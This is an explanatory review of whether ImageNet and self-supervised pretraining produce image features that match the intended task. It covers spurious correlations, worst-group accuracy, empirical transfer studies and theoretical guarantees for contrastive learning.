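# Do ImageNet Pretraining and Self-Supervised Learning Guarantee Features That Match the Intended Task?

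## What does it mean for a network's features to match the intended task?

A neural network that classifies images rarely learns its task from scratch. Engineers first train it on a large, general collection of photographs, a stage called pretraining. They then adapt it to the task they care about, the target task, for which they may have only a few thousand images. This works well if what the network learned from the general photographs is also what the target task requires. A bird classifier should respond to birds, but it may instead respond to something that happens to appear with them in the photographs, and on most of those photographs nobody would notice the difference.

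Such a classifier has two parts. The encoder, which holds nearly all the weights, turns an image into a vector of numbers called the representation. The head, often a single layer, turns that vector into an answer. In ResNet-50, a standard network with about 23 million weights, the representation is 2,048 numbers long. A feature is a property of the input that affects the representation or the answer, such as the shape of a beak or the colour of the background.

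### Pretraining with and without labels

The classic general collection is ImageNet. It had 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories as of August 2014, according to Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). The version that matters most for pretraining is a subset of 1,000 categories for an annual recognition contest. According to *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024), this subset has over a million training images and 50,000 validation images. Each image has one label, even if it shows other things. In pretraining with labels, engineers train the encoder and head together to name the category, then keep only the encoder.

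A single label carries little information about a picture. Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021) argue in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* that it often reduces the contents of an image to one concept from a fixed list. Self-supervised learning makes its targets from the data itself instead of using human labels, and there are several families of self-supervised methods.

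*A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) introduced SimCLR, a contrastive learning method that makes two copies of each image in a batch and alters them with random cropping, colour distortion and blur. The network has to pick out each copy's partner from all the other copies in the batch, so training pulls the features of partner copies together and pushes those of different images apart. With 8,192 images in a batch, there are 16,382 wrong candidates for each pair.

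Self-distillation methods, such as DINO by Caron and colleagues, need no wrong candidates. In DINO, a "student" network learns to reproduce the output of a "teacher" network that receives a different crop of the same image. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's. Centring and sharpening the teacher's output prevents the networks from producing the same output for every image.

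Masked-image methods hide patches of a picture and train the network to fill them in. The masked autoencoder (MAE) reconstructs the missing pixels, while later variants predict a learned description of the missing patches.

Image-text matching, which the model CLIP made popular, trains an image encoder and a text encoder together so that a photograph's representation lies close to that of its caption. It is a borderline case of self-supervised learning because people wrote the captions. Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) class it as weakly supervised in *DINOv3*.

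Researchers have become more ambitious as models have grown. Siméoni and colleagues trained a self-supervised encoder with 7 billion weights, which they present as a universal visual encoder that can be used frozen. In their tests, the frozen encoder beat specialised fine-tuned systems at detecting objects and dividing a scene into its parts.

### Two ways to adapt an encoder

A linear probe takes less computation than full fine-tuning, which continues to train all the weights on the target data. The probe keeps the encoder frozen and trains only a linear classifier, which gives each class a score *w·h + b*, where *h* is the representation. The encoder doesn't have to run while the probe trains. *CanViT* (2026) computed the representations of ImageNet images once for each of five smaller DINOv3 models, stored them on disk and trained the probes on them.

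Researchers often use the accuracy of a linear probe as a proxy for the quality of the representation. Chen and colleagues, for example, report 76.5% linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet for their best self-supervised encoder, matching a ResNet-50 trained on labels. A good result after full fine-tuning is harder to interpret because fine-tuning can change the representation, so the useful feature may have been learned during pretraining or from the target data.

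### Intended and spurious features

An intended feature, which many papers call a "core feature", is a property of the input that defines the correct answer to the target task. A spurious feature correlates with the correct answer in the training data but doesn't define it, so the correlation may not hold in other data. A standard example is a classifier that mistakes a cow on sand for a camel because the camels in its training data stood in deserts.

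*Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this by splitting the input into two parts, *c* and *s*. Given the label *y*, *c* is core if its distribution is the same in training and at test, p_train(c | y) = p_test(c | y), and *s* is spurious if its distribution differs, p_train(s | y) ≠ p_test(s | y).

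The formal definition is weaker than the verbal one because it requires only that a feature keep the same relation to the label across one training set and one test set. If every cow in both sets stands on grass, grass counts as a core feature, even though it is not part of what makes an animal a cow. The data alone therefore can't determine which feature is intended. A person has to specify it, either by stating the task or by choosing test images in which cows and grass don't always appear together.

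Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built Waterbirds, a dataset that deliberately places some birds on mismatched backgrounds. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto water backgrounds (ocean or lake) or land backgrounds (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The label is the type of bird, waterbird or landbird, and the background is the spurious feature. In the training data, 95% of waterbirds appear against water and 95% of landbirds against land.

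Suppose 1,000 images are built the same way, with 950 showing a bird against its usual background and 50 showing one against an unusual background. A classifier that uses only the background, and labels every image with water "waterbird", scores 95% overall but 0% on the 50. A classifier that uses only the bird, and mislabels 8% of birds whatever the background, scores 92% overall and about 92% on the 50. Choosing between them by average accuracy would therefore favor the one that ignores the bird.

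Worst-group accuracy exposes the difference. Sagawa and colleagues sort the images into groups, one for each combination of label *y* and spurious feature *a*, compute the accuracy within each group, and report the lowest:

worst-group accuracy = min over (y, a) of P(answer is correct | y, a)

The example has four groups. The background-only classifier gets 100% on landbirds over land and waterbirds over water, and 0% on the other two, so its worst-group accuracy is 0%. Real networks tend to fall between the extremes. For example, a ResNet-50 that Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned on Waterbirds reached 97.3% accuracy on average and 60.0% on its worst group.

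The same paper includes two more benchmarks of this kind, built from existing datasets. CelebA consists of photographs of celebrities' faces. MultiNLI consists of pairs of sentences, and the task is to decide whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither.

| Benchmark | Label | Spurious feature | Groups | Training examples | Smallest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | waterbird or landbird | water or land background | 4 | 4,795 | 56 (waterbirds on land) |
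| CelebA | blond or dark hair | gender | 4 | 162,770 | 1,387 (blond men) |
| MultiNLI | entailed, neutral or contradicted | negation word in the second sentence | 6 | 206,175 | 1,521 (entailed, with negation) |

Waterbirds and CelebA are less alike than the table suggests. On Waterbirds, the background alone is nearly enough to classify the training set. On CelebA, gender alone is a poor predictor of hair color. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) lists 71,629 dark-haired women, 66,874 dark-haired men and 24,267 blonds, of whom 22,880 are women. By these counts, a rule that calls every woman blond and every man dark would be right about 55% of the time, while always answering "dark" would be right 85% of the time. Because most blonds are women, gender can still help when the hair itself is ambiguous, but it is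 useful only as a supplement.

In MultiNLI, most second sentences contain no negation word, and of the 14,671 that do, about three quarters contradict the first sentence. Whether this correlation is spurious is debatable. Holstege and colleagues concede that a classifier may need negation words to judge entailment, whereas it hardly needs a lake in the background to recognize a duck.

Worst-group accuracy is also a limited test. It can only reveal reliance on spurious features that someone has already identified and labeled in the test images. And a low score doesn't necessarily mean the model relies on the background. In the Waterbirds dataset, waterbirds make up less than a quarter of the training images, and a model that classifies them poorly on every background will have low worst-group accuracy even without relying on the background.

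Even two results on Waterbirds may come from different splits. Sagawa and colleagues balanced the backgrounds within each bird type in their validation and test sets so that the rare combinations would have enough images to measure accuracy. They then computed average accuracy by weighting each group by its share of the training set. Holstege and colleagues used a validation set with the same skew as the training set. It contains 13 waterbirds on land, so a single image changes the accuracy on that group by almost eight percentage points.

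### Present, readable, used

The claim that a network's features match the task can be about what information the representation contains, how easily a head can extract that information, or what the finished model does.

On the weakest reading, the intended feature is *present*, meaning that some function, however complicated, could recover it from the representation. An encoder that merely copied the pixels would meet this standard for every visual task. But pretraining may lead an encoder to discard information the task needs. SimCLR's colour distortion, for example, trains the network to give similar representations to a picture in its true colours and in distorted ones, which encourages it to discard colour. This does little harm when the task is to separate dogs from cats, but it could do a great deal when the task is to identify hair colour, because no head can recover information the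 encoder has discarded.

Chen and colleagues used the distortion because crops of one photograph tend to have similar colours. They suspected that a network could match the crops by colour histogram and learn little else. When they altered the images in only one way, the network could match views of the same photograph almost perfectly, but its representation was still poor. Success at the pretraining task therefore did not show that the network had learned useful features.

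A feature is *readable* if a simple head can extract it after training on little data. A linear probe measures this, but readability is always relative to a particular kind of head. Caron and colleagues tested frozen encoders with a linear probe and with a nearest-neighbour rule, which gives a new image the label that prevails among the most similar stored ones. On the same small transformer architecture, the self-supervised method MoCo v2 scored higher than BYOL, another such method, under the linear probe (72.7% to 71.4%). The nearest-neighbour rule reversed the ranking, with BYOL ahead 66.6% to 64.4%, although neither encoder had changed between the two tests.

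The claim that matters in deployment is that the adapted model *uses* the intended feature, so that its answer depends on the bird and does not change with the background. An experiment by Holstege and colleagues shows how far a model's use of a feature can lag behind the feature's readability. They fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, froze it and fitted linear probes to its representation. Before fitting some of the probes, they applied whitening, a linear transformation that makes the representation vary equally in every direction. Whitening raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 percentage points.

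Whitening adds no information about birds. It is also essentially reversible, so any linear rule that a probe can express after whitening was open to it before. The better rule had been within reach all along, and ordinary training had settled on another. (On MultiNLI whitening made no statistically significant difference, so it is no general cure.)

A model that relies on the intended feature must have it in a form that its own head can read, and any feature a head can read must be present in the representation. Neither implication holds in reverse. High average scores from a frozen encoder, like those Siméoni and colleagues report, are good evidence that it holds a lot of information in usable form. But if birds appear against the same backgrounds in the test photographs as in the training photographs, a high average doesn't show whether the model relies on the bird or the lake behind it.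 Similarly, a theorem might guarantee that some linear head on a pretrained representation has low error on the target task, but training on the target data may still produce a different head that does equally well on those data and relies on the background.

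## How well do pretrained features transfer in practice?

Engineers trust pretrained encoders mainly because they have worked on many new tasks over more than a decade. Before that, researchers designed image features by hand, using formulas that summarised the edges or colours in each patch of an image. *DeCAF* (Donahue, Jia and colleagues, 2013) used a frozen network, already trained to sort images into ImageNet's 1,000 categories, and fed the output of one of its last layers to a simple classifier for each new dataset.

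On Caltech-101, a collection of object photographs, this method reached 86.9% accuracy with 30 training images per category, compared with 84.3% for the best earlier method, which combined five hand-designed features. With one training image per category, it reached 33.0%. The frozen features also beat hand-designed features at telling bird species apart (58.8% to 56.8%) and at naming types of scene (40.9% to 38.0%), although the network was trained to name objects. The same architecture with random weights did only about as well as hand-designed features, so the improvement came from training on ImageNet.

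Razavian, Azizpour and colleagues (2014), in *CNN Features off-the-shelf*, ran a similar test with another ImageNet network, OverFeat. Its frozen features beat the best earlier method on PASCAL VOC, a set of photos of everyday objects. On indoor scenes, birds and flowers, they fell short until Razavian and colleagues added cropped and rotated copies of the training images and rescaled the features. These changes raised accuracy on flowers from 74.7% to 86.8%, compared with 80.7% for the best rival method. That rival cut each flower out of its background before classifying it, while OverFeat's features described the whole picture. Doing better without this step is more impressive as engineering, but some of the six-point lead may have come from leaves and other background rather than the flowers themselves.

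### ImageNet accuracy as a predictor

*Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Kornblith, Shlens and Le, 2018) tested whether networks that are more accurate on ImageNet also have better features for other tasks. It compared 16 networks, with ImageNet accuracy from 71.6% to 80.8%, on 12 datasets of subjects such as food, birds, cars, textures and scenes. The datasets had between 2,040 and 75,750 training images. Kornblith and colleagues trained all 16 networks on ImageNet themselves with the same settings, so that differences in training would not obscure the comparison.

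"Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?" reports that ImageNet accuracy and average transfer accuracy had a correlation of 0.99 for linear classifiers on frozen features and 0.96 after full fine-tuning. The paper converts each accuracy *p* to its log odds, log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), before averaging over the datasets, because going from 98% to 99% halves the errors, while going from 50% to 51% barely changes them. Fine-tuning a pretrained network also beat training the same network from scratch in 189 of 192 combinations of network and dataset, and came close to its best accuracy about 17 times faster.

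Ranking the networks by ImageNet accuracy gave almost the same order as ranking them by average accuracy on a dozen other datasets. This is probably the best single piece of evidence for trusting ImageNet features.

The same experiments also show how easily the correlation can break. Kornblith and colleagues found four common training choices that hardly affected ImageNet accuracy but made the frozen features much worse for other tasks. One was label smoothing, which trains the network towards slightly less than full confidence in the correct label. Together the four choices changed ImageNet accuracy by less than one percentage point, yet they changed transfer accuracy about as much as replacing the best of the 16 networks with the worst. When Kornblith and colleagues used publicly available networks, which differed in these settings, the correlation for frozen features was low and not statistically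 significant. An engineer who simply downloads the encoder with the highest ImageNet score is in that second situation, not the first. (Fine-tuned networks were much less sensitive to the settings.)

Cars and aircraft were a different kind of exception, where pretraining barely improved accuracy. The best network reached 93.3% on cars with pretraining and 92.7% without it, and 89.0% against 88.8% on aircraft. ImageNet has 12,455 car photographs, more than the 8,144 in the car dataset's training set, so a shortage of them can't explain the small gain. But ImageNet sorts its cars into 10 broad types, while the target task has 196 classes defined by make, model and year. Training on ImageNet's labels therefore did little to teach the network the differences that the new task depends on.

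### When a random start does as well

Pretraining helps less as the target dataset grows. *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training* (He, Girshick and Dollár, 2018) compared pretrained and randomly initialised networks on COCO, a dataset for locating objects in photographs. The score, average precision (AP), runs from 0 to 100 and measures how well a network finds the objects and how accurately it draws boxes around them.

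With all 118,287 training images and a typical training schedule, the pretrained network scored 40.3 and the randomly initialised network scored 36.8. When both trained three times as long, the randomly initialised network caught up, scoring 41.3 to the pretrained network's 41.1. With only 10,000 images, it also caught up (25.9 to 26.0), even though He and colleagues had chosen the training settings to suit the pretrained network. With 3,500 images, however, it scored only 9.3 to the pretrained network's 16.0, and with 1,000 images it scored 3.5 to 9.9.

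The result at 1,000 images is good evidence that pretraining helps. Both networks fitted the training images equally well, but the pretrained one did much better on new images. There were too few target images to single out a solution that would generalise, and pretraining supplied some of the missing information.

The number of training images at which this advantage disappears varies by dataset. On PASCAL VOC, the pretrained network still led by about five points (82.7 to 77.6) with 15,000 training images. He and colleagues suspect that this is because each VOC image contains less information. VOC has about 2.3 labelled objects per image and 20 categories, compared with about 7 objects per image and 80 categories in COCO.

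When the target dataset is large, high accuracy after fine-tuning is weak evidence of good pretrained features, because a randomly initialised network can do just as well. Pretraining can also slightly reduce accuracy if the target task differs from the pretraining task. ImageNet's category labels identify what is in a picture but not where it is, and when He and colleagues counted a predicted box as correct only if it closely overlapped the true one, randomly initialised networks led pretrained ones by about one point.

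### Pictures from outside the web

The 12 datasets that Kornblith and colleagues used all came from the web, often through keyword searches on Flickr or a search engine. In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) therefore chose six datasets that experts had collected for practical purposes. They fine-tuned 19 ImageNet networks on each, with extensive tuning.

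The table covers the networks with ImageNet accuracy above 70%. The slope is the number of points gained on the target task for each additional point on ImageNet. All target scores are on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Dataset | Task | Correlation | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech Camera Traps | identify wild animals | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| APTOS 2019 | grade diabetic eye disease | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Human Protein Atlas | identify proteins in microscope images | 0.26 | 0.29 |
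| SIIM-ISIC | detect melanoma | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| Cassava | identify leaf diseases | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| EuroSAT | classify land use from satellite images | 0.05 | 0.00 |

Networks that scored ten points higher on ImageNet scored about one point higher on camera traps and a tenth of a point higher on eye disease. On EuroSAT, every network above 60% on ImageNet already scored over 98.5%, so there was little left to gain. Eye disease scores had more room to improve. Fang and colleagues raised them by at least 3 points on the same scale with larger images, more varied alterations of the training images and extra data. A 50-layer network trained this way did about as well as a 152-layer one, so the improvement didn't come from using a better ImageNet architecture.

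These correlations aren't directly comparable with the 0.99 of Kornblith and colleagues, who averaged over 12 datasets and so smoothed out much of the noise in each. But Fang and colleagues found a strong correlation when they applied their own procedure to CIFAR-10, one of the web datasets, so the procedure probably didn't cause the difference. They also found that a network's average score on the other practical datasets helped predict its score on a given one, beyond what its ImageNet accuracy could predict. EuroSAT was again the exception. Some networks seem to be generally better at tasks of this kind, but ImageNet accuracy is a poor way to identify them.

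Visual similarity to ImageNet is also a poor guide to where ImageNet progress will help. Photographs of cassava leaves look far more like ImageNet photographs than microscope images of proteins do, yet the protein dataset had the steepest slope and the cassava dataset one of the flattest.

The choice of pretraining images also matters when pretraining uses no labels. In *When Does Contrastive Visual Representation Learning Work?*, Cole, Yang and colleagues (2021) trained the contrastive method SimCLR separately on a million images from each of four collections: ImageNet, photographs of plants and animals (iNat21), scenes (Places365) and satellite images (GLC20). They fitted linear classifiers to the frozen features. On each collection, the encoder pretrained on images from that collection did best. On plants and animals, for example, it scored 49.3%, compared with 37.3% for the ImageNet encoder,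 which came second. The satellite encoder beat the ImageNet encoder on satellite images even though its pretraining collection was much less varied.

Cole and colleagues found that pooling the image collections before pretraining brought no significant improvement, and that doubling the images from 500,000 to a million typically added only one or two points. The self-supervised features were surprisingly sensitive to the resolution of the pretraining images.

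### Encoders trained without labels

Self-supervised learning doesn't tie features to a fixed list of categories, so it might avoid the problem with cars. *How Well Do Self-Supervised Models Transfer?* (Ericsson, Gouk and Hospedales, 2020) compared 13 self-supervised encoders with a supervised one on 40 tasks. All 14 were ResNet-50 networks pretrained on the same 1.28 million ImageNet images, though they differed in how long they were trained and how the images were altered.

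The table below shows some of their results for frozen encoders, in per cent. DeepCluster-v2 and SwAV are clustering methods, which sort images into groups during training and teach the network to predict each image's group. In the last two columns, the classifier chose among five classes after seeing 20 labelled images of each, so guessing would score 20%.

| Encoder | ImageNet | Average of 11 datasets | Cars, all classes | Cars, five classes | Skin lesions, five classes |
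|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 77.2 | 73.8 | 44.9 | 82.7 | 48.8 |
| DeepCluster-v2 | 75.2 | 78.9 | 58.6 | 69.5 | 49.9 |
| SwAV | 75.3 | 78.0 | 54.1 | 67.8 | 47.1 |
| BYOL | 74.3 | 77.1 | 56.4 | 71.0 | 53.8 |
| SimCLR | 69.3 | 72.6 | 43.7 | 64.0 | 53.0 |
| MoCo (first version) | 60.6 | 62.4 | 28.0 | 53.0 | 53.8 |

With frozen features, only four of the 13 self-supervised encoders beat the supervised one on the 11-dataset average, by up to five points, although the supervised encoder led on ImageNet itself. After full fine-tuning, three had a higher average than the supervised encoder, and the largest lead shrank to about one point.

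No encoder was best at everything. DeepCluster-v2 did well on photographs like those in ImageNet, but Ericsson and colleagues found that it and SwAV did less well on medical skin images and on tasks other than recognition, such as finding objects. The first version of MoCo had the second-lowest ImageNet score but tied with BYOL for the best score on skin lesions. Every encoder did poorly on the five-class chest X-ray test, where the top score was 31.5%.

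The supervised and self-supervised encoders rank in opposite orders in the two columns for cars. This may be because five randomly chosen car models often differ in body type, which ImageNet's broad car labels cover, while separating all 196 classes requires finer distinctions. The tests also used different classifiers. The five-class test assigned each image to the class with the nearest average representation, while the other fitted a linear classifier to the full training set. Either way, calling one encoder's features "better" means little without specifying the task, the amount of data and the type of classifier.

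Cole and colleagues, by contrast, found that self-supervised learning did much worse than supervised learning at fine-grained classification. A network trained from scratch on iNat21's species labels reached 79.1% accuracy, about 30 points higher than a linear classifier on SimCLR features learned from the same dataset. BYOL, a newer method, narrowed the gap to about 25 points. The gap between SimCLR and supervised training was about 10 points on ImageNet and about 4 on scene classification.

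The two findings are consistent because the supervised networks learned from different labels. Cole and colleagues tested a network on the same distinctions it had been trained on, whereas Ericsson and colleagues used one trained on ImageNet's labels, which are too coarse to distinguish car models. Labels seem to help most when they draw the distinctions that the target task requires. The choice of self-supervised method also matters, since SimCLR did no better than the supervised encoder on the full set of cars.

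Ericsson and colleagues also found that the top self-supervised encoders preserve colour less well than the supervised one, presumably because of how these methods alter images during training. *The Influences of Color and Shape Features in Visual Contrastive Learning* (2023) appears to contradict this, concluding that contrastive representations rely more on colour than supervised ones and contain less information about shape. Both could be true, since an encoder can lose fine differences in colour and still organise images largely by the colour that remains. But neither paper alone is a sound basis for choosing an encoder for a task that depends on colour.

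Small differences between methods' ImageNet scores are even weaker evidence of how well their features transfer. *Self-supervised Benchmark Lottery on ImageNet* (2025) compared 12 self-supervised methods on five variants of ImageNet and found that some with good ImageNet scores did significantly worse on the variants.

### Newer frozen encoders

Frozen features have since become much better. Siméoni and colleagues fitted linear probes to their 7-billion-weight encoder, DINOv3, on 12 small datasets and obtained an average of 93.0%. It scored 95.0% on cars and 88.2% on aircraft. The best frozen self-supervised encoders that Ericsson and colleagues compared had scored 58.6% and 54.5% on those tasks. DINOv3 has about 300 times as many weights as a ResNet-50, so the improvement can't be credited to the training method alone. Still, the old weakness has largely gone for someone who only wants to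 classify cars with a frozen encoder.

AM-RADIOv2.5, which learned by imitating several other pretrained encoders, had a higher average than DINOv3 in that comparison, at 93.9%. It was clearly ahead on aircraft (91.7%), but DINOv3 had a small lead on birds, 92.4% to 91.5%.

*CanViT* provides some independent confirmation of the published results for the smaller DINOv3 models. It reports new linear probes for five of them, and all matched or exceeded the DINOv3 team's published accuracy on ImageNet-ReaL, a version of the ImageNet test with corrected labels.

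Kornblith and colleagues had already used 11 of the 12 small datasets, so these consist of pictures from the web. Fang and colleagues had conjectured that a large enough model, trained on enough web images, could do well on most tests of this kind because the test images resemble its training images. The DINOv3 scores fit that conjecture. They give good reason to expect strong results on another set of ordinary photographs, but much less reason to expect them on microscope slides.

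### What a transfer score can show

A high transfer score shows that the classifier can find useful features in images like those in the test set, but it doesn't show which features the classifier used.

The camera-trap images are a good example because each camera stays in one place, so its pictures share a background and a model could learn which animals tend to pass which camera. The dataset has two test sets, one from the same locations as the training images and one from new locations. Fang and colleagues used only the first, which suited their question about ImageNet progress but can't show whether a model recognises the animal or the place. Some frames are labelled with an animal that isn't visible, because every frame in a sequence gets the same label. A correct answer on such a frame must be a guess or depend on something other than the animal.

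Donahue and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise office objects in product photographs from Amazon and tested them on webcam pictures. A linear classifier got 11% right with hand-designed features and 52% with frozen ImageNet features. When they instead trained the same kind of classifier on a small number of webcam pictures, it reached 78% with the same frozen features. The features therefore contained the information needed for the webcam pictures, in a form a linear classifier could use. The classifier trained on product photographs had learned a rule that made poor use of that information, and testing it on more product photographs could not have revealed the problem.

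## What can be proved about pretrained features?

Transfer experiments cover only the datasets that researchers have tried. A proof could cover more tasks, but no proof can guarantee that an encoder's features will work for all of them. If an encoder gives two images the same representation, every head must give them the same answer, so it will misclassify at least one of them in any task that puts them in different classes.

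An encoder can avoid this by giving every image its own representation, but a linear probe would still fail on most of the tasks one could define. Cover's theorem, from 1965, gives the exact count. It concerns *n* points in *d* dimensions in general position, which here means that any *d* of them are linearly independent. There are 2ⁿ ways to divide the points between two classes. The number of these that a hyperplane through the origin can separate is

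2 × Σ C(n − 1, k), summed over k from 0 to d − 1

where C(n − 1, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from n − 1. For four points in a plane, this gives 2 × (1 + 3) = 8 of the 16 labelings. A probe with a constant term *b* has in effect one more dimension, which raises the count to 14. If the points are the corners of a square, the two labelings still out of reach are those that put opposite corners in the same class and neighbouring corners in different ones.

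The same formula applies to the 2,048 numbers that ResNet-50 computes for each image. If the images' features are in general position, hyperplanes without a constant term can separate every labeling of up to 2,048 images, exactly half the labelings of 4,096, and fewer than one in 10⁸⁰⁰ of the labelings of 10,000.

Cover's theorem implies that any guarantee about a linear probe has to assume something about the task. It doesn't show that natural tasks are hard, because it counts all labelings equally, and nearly all of them are random assignments that nobody would want a classifier to learn. Many natural tasks have turned out to be easy.

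### Images alone do not reveal their factors

One way to avoid assumptions about the task would be to recover the factors that produced the images, such as the object, its position and the lighting, since any sensible task depends on some of them. Researchers call a representation disentangled if changing one factor changes only one part of it. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that no method can learn such a representation from unlabelled images without further assumptions about both the method and the data.

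The idea of the proof is easiest to see with two independent factors, z₁ and z₂, that both follow the standard bell curve. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2, which are also independent and follow the same curve. u₁ and u₂ could have produced any collection of images that z₁ and z₂ could have produced. An algorithm that receives only the images can't determine which pair is real, and a representation that separates one pair mixes the other. Locatello and colleagues showed that infinitely many such substitutes exist for any set of two or more independent factors, whether or not they follow a bell curve. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that the result holds even with infinitely many images.

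The theorem covers arbitrary data, but real images may have structure that singles out the right factors. Locatello and colleagues looked for signs of this by training more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven datasets. The random seed and the training settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and they found no reliable way to pick out the good models without labels.

The 45-degree rotation is harmless for a linear probe, however, because any linear function of z₁ and z₂ is also a linear function of u₁ and u₂. The theorem matters more for classification when the substitute factors are a nonlinear function of the real ones, because a linear probe may then fail to recover a factor that the representation still contains.

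The theorem does not apply to the positive results because their algorithms receive more than single images. Most use pairs of images known to be related.

### Pairs from the same class

*A Theoretical Analysis of Contrastive Unsupervised Representation Learning* (Arora, Khandeparkar and colleagues, 2019) assumes that every image comes from a hidden class, such as "dog". Each related pair consists of two images drawn independently from the same class, and training contrasts them with an image from a randomly chosen class. The target task is to tell apart two of these hidden classes.

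Let *f* be any encoder that the network could become, L(f) its contrastive loss, and τ the probability that two randomly chosen classes are the same. With enough unlabelled data, the encoder that training selects satisfies

average loss on two-class tasks ≤ (L(f) − τ) / (1 − τ)

This result holds for a simple linear head that compares an image's representation with the average representation of each class. The proof uses the fact that contrastive training already includes a crude classifier, which checks whether an image's representation is closer to that of its partner than to that of the contrasting image. The partner and the contrasting image each represent their class with a single example. Because the loss function is convex, replacing each example's representation with its class average cannot increase the expected loss.

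The guarantee is about the average task. With 100 equally common classes, there are 4,950 possible pairs. Suppose an encoder has a loss of 1 on the 99 pairs that involve one particular class and is perfect on the rest. Its average loss is only 0.02, but it is useless for a target task that involves telling that class from another.

A good encoder may also have a high contrastive loss. Arora and colleagues give examples in which contrastive learning selects a useless encoder over a perfect one. Suppose only two encoders are available. The first places images of class A at (1, 3) and (1, −3), and images of class B at (−1, 3) and (−1, −3), so the first coordinate separates the classes perfectly. The second sends every image to (0, 0). Under the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − f(x)·(f(x⁺) − f(x⁻))), where x⁺ is the partner and x⁻ the contrasting image, the perfect encoder has an average loss of 4.75 and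 the useless one has a loss of 1. The perfect encoder's loss is higher because its large second coordinate, which is irrelevant to the class, can place images of the same class far apart. An encoder without this coordinate would have a loss of only 0.5, so the failure occurs only if no such encoder is available.

Arora and colleagues tested the theory on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and formed the pairs from the labels so that their assumption held. A linear head on the contrastive features averaged 93.2% accuracy on two-class tasks. It reached 36.9% on all 100 classes at once, a task the theorem doesn't cover.

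Ordinary contrastive learning violates the assumption that the two images in a pair are independent draws from the same class. Two crops of one photograph of a dog also share the same individual dog, lawn and afternoon light. If the images were independent draws, the lawn would help to match them only to the extent that dogs tend to appear on lawns. With two crops, an encoder can match them by the lawn even if it ignores the dog.

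### Chains of altered images

In *Provable Guarantees for Self-Supervised Deep Learning with Spectral Contrastive Loss*, HaoChen, Wei and colleagues (2021) dropped the independence assumption. They considered a graph whose points are all the altered copies that any possible natural image could produce. An edge joins two copies if the same natural image can produce both, and its weight is the probability of producing that pair. Two very different French bulldogs may share no altered copy, but a chain of intermediate bulldogs can connect them. A bulldog and a cat should have almost no such connection.

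Their loss function is a variant of the usual contrastive loss:

L(f) = −2 E[f(x)·f(x⁺)] + E[(f(x)·f(x⁻))²]

Here x and x⁺ are altered copies of one image, and x⁻ is an altered copy of an independently chosen image. HaoChen and colleagues proved that minimising this loss amounts to spectral clustering, which describes each point of a graph using the leading eigenvectors of a matrix of the graph's edge weights. Points in the same well-connected cluster get similar representations.

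The guarantee depends on two quantities. The first, α, is the error of the best possible classifier that has to name the class from an altered copy. It is small if alterations rarely make images of different classes look the same. The second, ρ, measures how well the graph holds together. For a representation of *k* numbers, divide the graph into k/2 parts (rounded down) and find the part with the largest share of its edge weight leading outside it. The smallest value that this share can take, over all possible divisions, is ρ. If *k* is at least twice the number of classes and the network can represent a minimiser of the loss, then

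error of the best linear probe ≤ Õ(α / ρ²)

where Õ hides constant factors and logarithms of *k*. Leaving those aside, α = 0.0001 and ρ = 0.1 would give an error of at most 1%. With ρ = 0.01, the bound would be 100%, which is no guarantee at all.

HaoChen and colleagues argue that α is tiny for classes like huskies and Birman cats. It may be larger for finer distinctions, since a close crop of a wheel could come from many of the 196 car models on which ImageNet features did poorly. If the alterations erase what defines the class, as strong colour distortion can erase hair colour, α is certainly large and the bound is useless.

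Even when both assumptions hold, the theorem can apply equally to the intended feature and an unintended one. Suppose bird photographs fall into four separate clusters, one for each combination of bird type and background. If the representation has more than eight numbers, the theorem covers both naming the bird and naming the background, because each task merges whole clusters. Both features are then readable, and which one a trained head uses depends partly on factors such as its initial weights.

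The bound also applies only to average error on data from the same distribution as the training images, so worst-group accuracy can still be poor.

### What the alterations leave unchanged

*Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* addresses more directly which features an encoder retains. In it, von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021) write an image as x = f(c, s), where the content *c* is everything that the alterations never change and the style *s* is everything they may change. An altered copy differs from the original in only part of its style. The function *f* must be smooth and invertible, and every style variable must have some chance of changing. Content and style may be correlated.

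The encoder *g* has as many outputs as there are content variables, and training minimises

E‖g(x) − g(x̃)‖² − H(g(x))

The first term is the distance between the representations of an image and its altered copy x̃. The second term, the entropy *H*, lowers the loss when the encoder spreads the representations of images out. Von Kügelgen and colleagues proved that with infinite data, any smooth encoder that minimises this loss contains all the information about content and no additional information about style. If its output depended directly on style, the image and its copy would have different representations and the first term would rise. If it lost some of the content, the entropy would fall. They argue that SimCLR approximately minimises the same loss, because pushing the representations of different images apart also spreads them out.

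The theorem guarantees that the encoder's features contain the content, but not that a linear probe can recover it, because the encoder may transform the content by any invertible function. In a small simulation with five content and five style variables, however, linear regression explained 98% of the variance in the content.

The simulation also shows that style can still be predicted from a representation after the encoder has removed the style variable. The representation explained 7% of the variance in style when style was independent of content, but 80% when style depended on content, presumably because the content then carries information about style.

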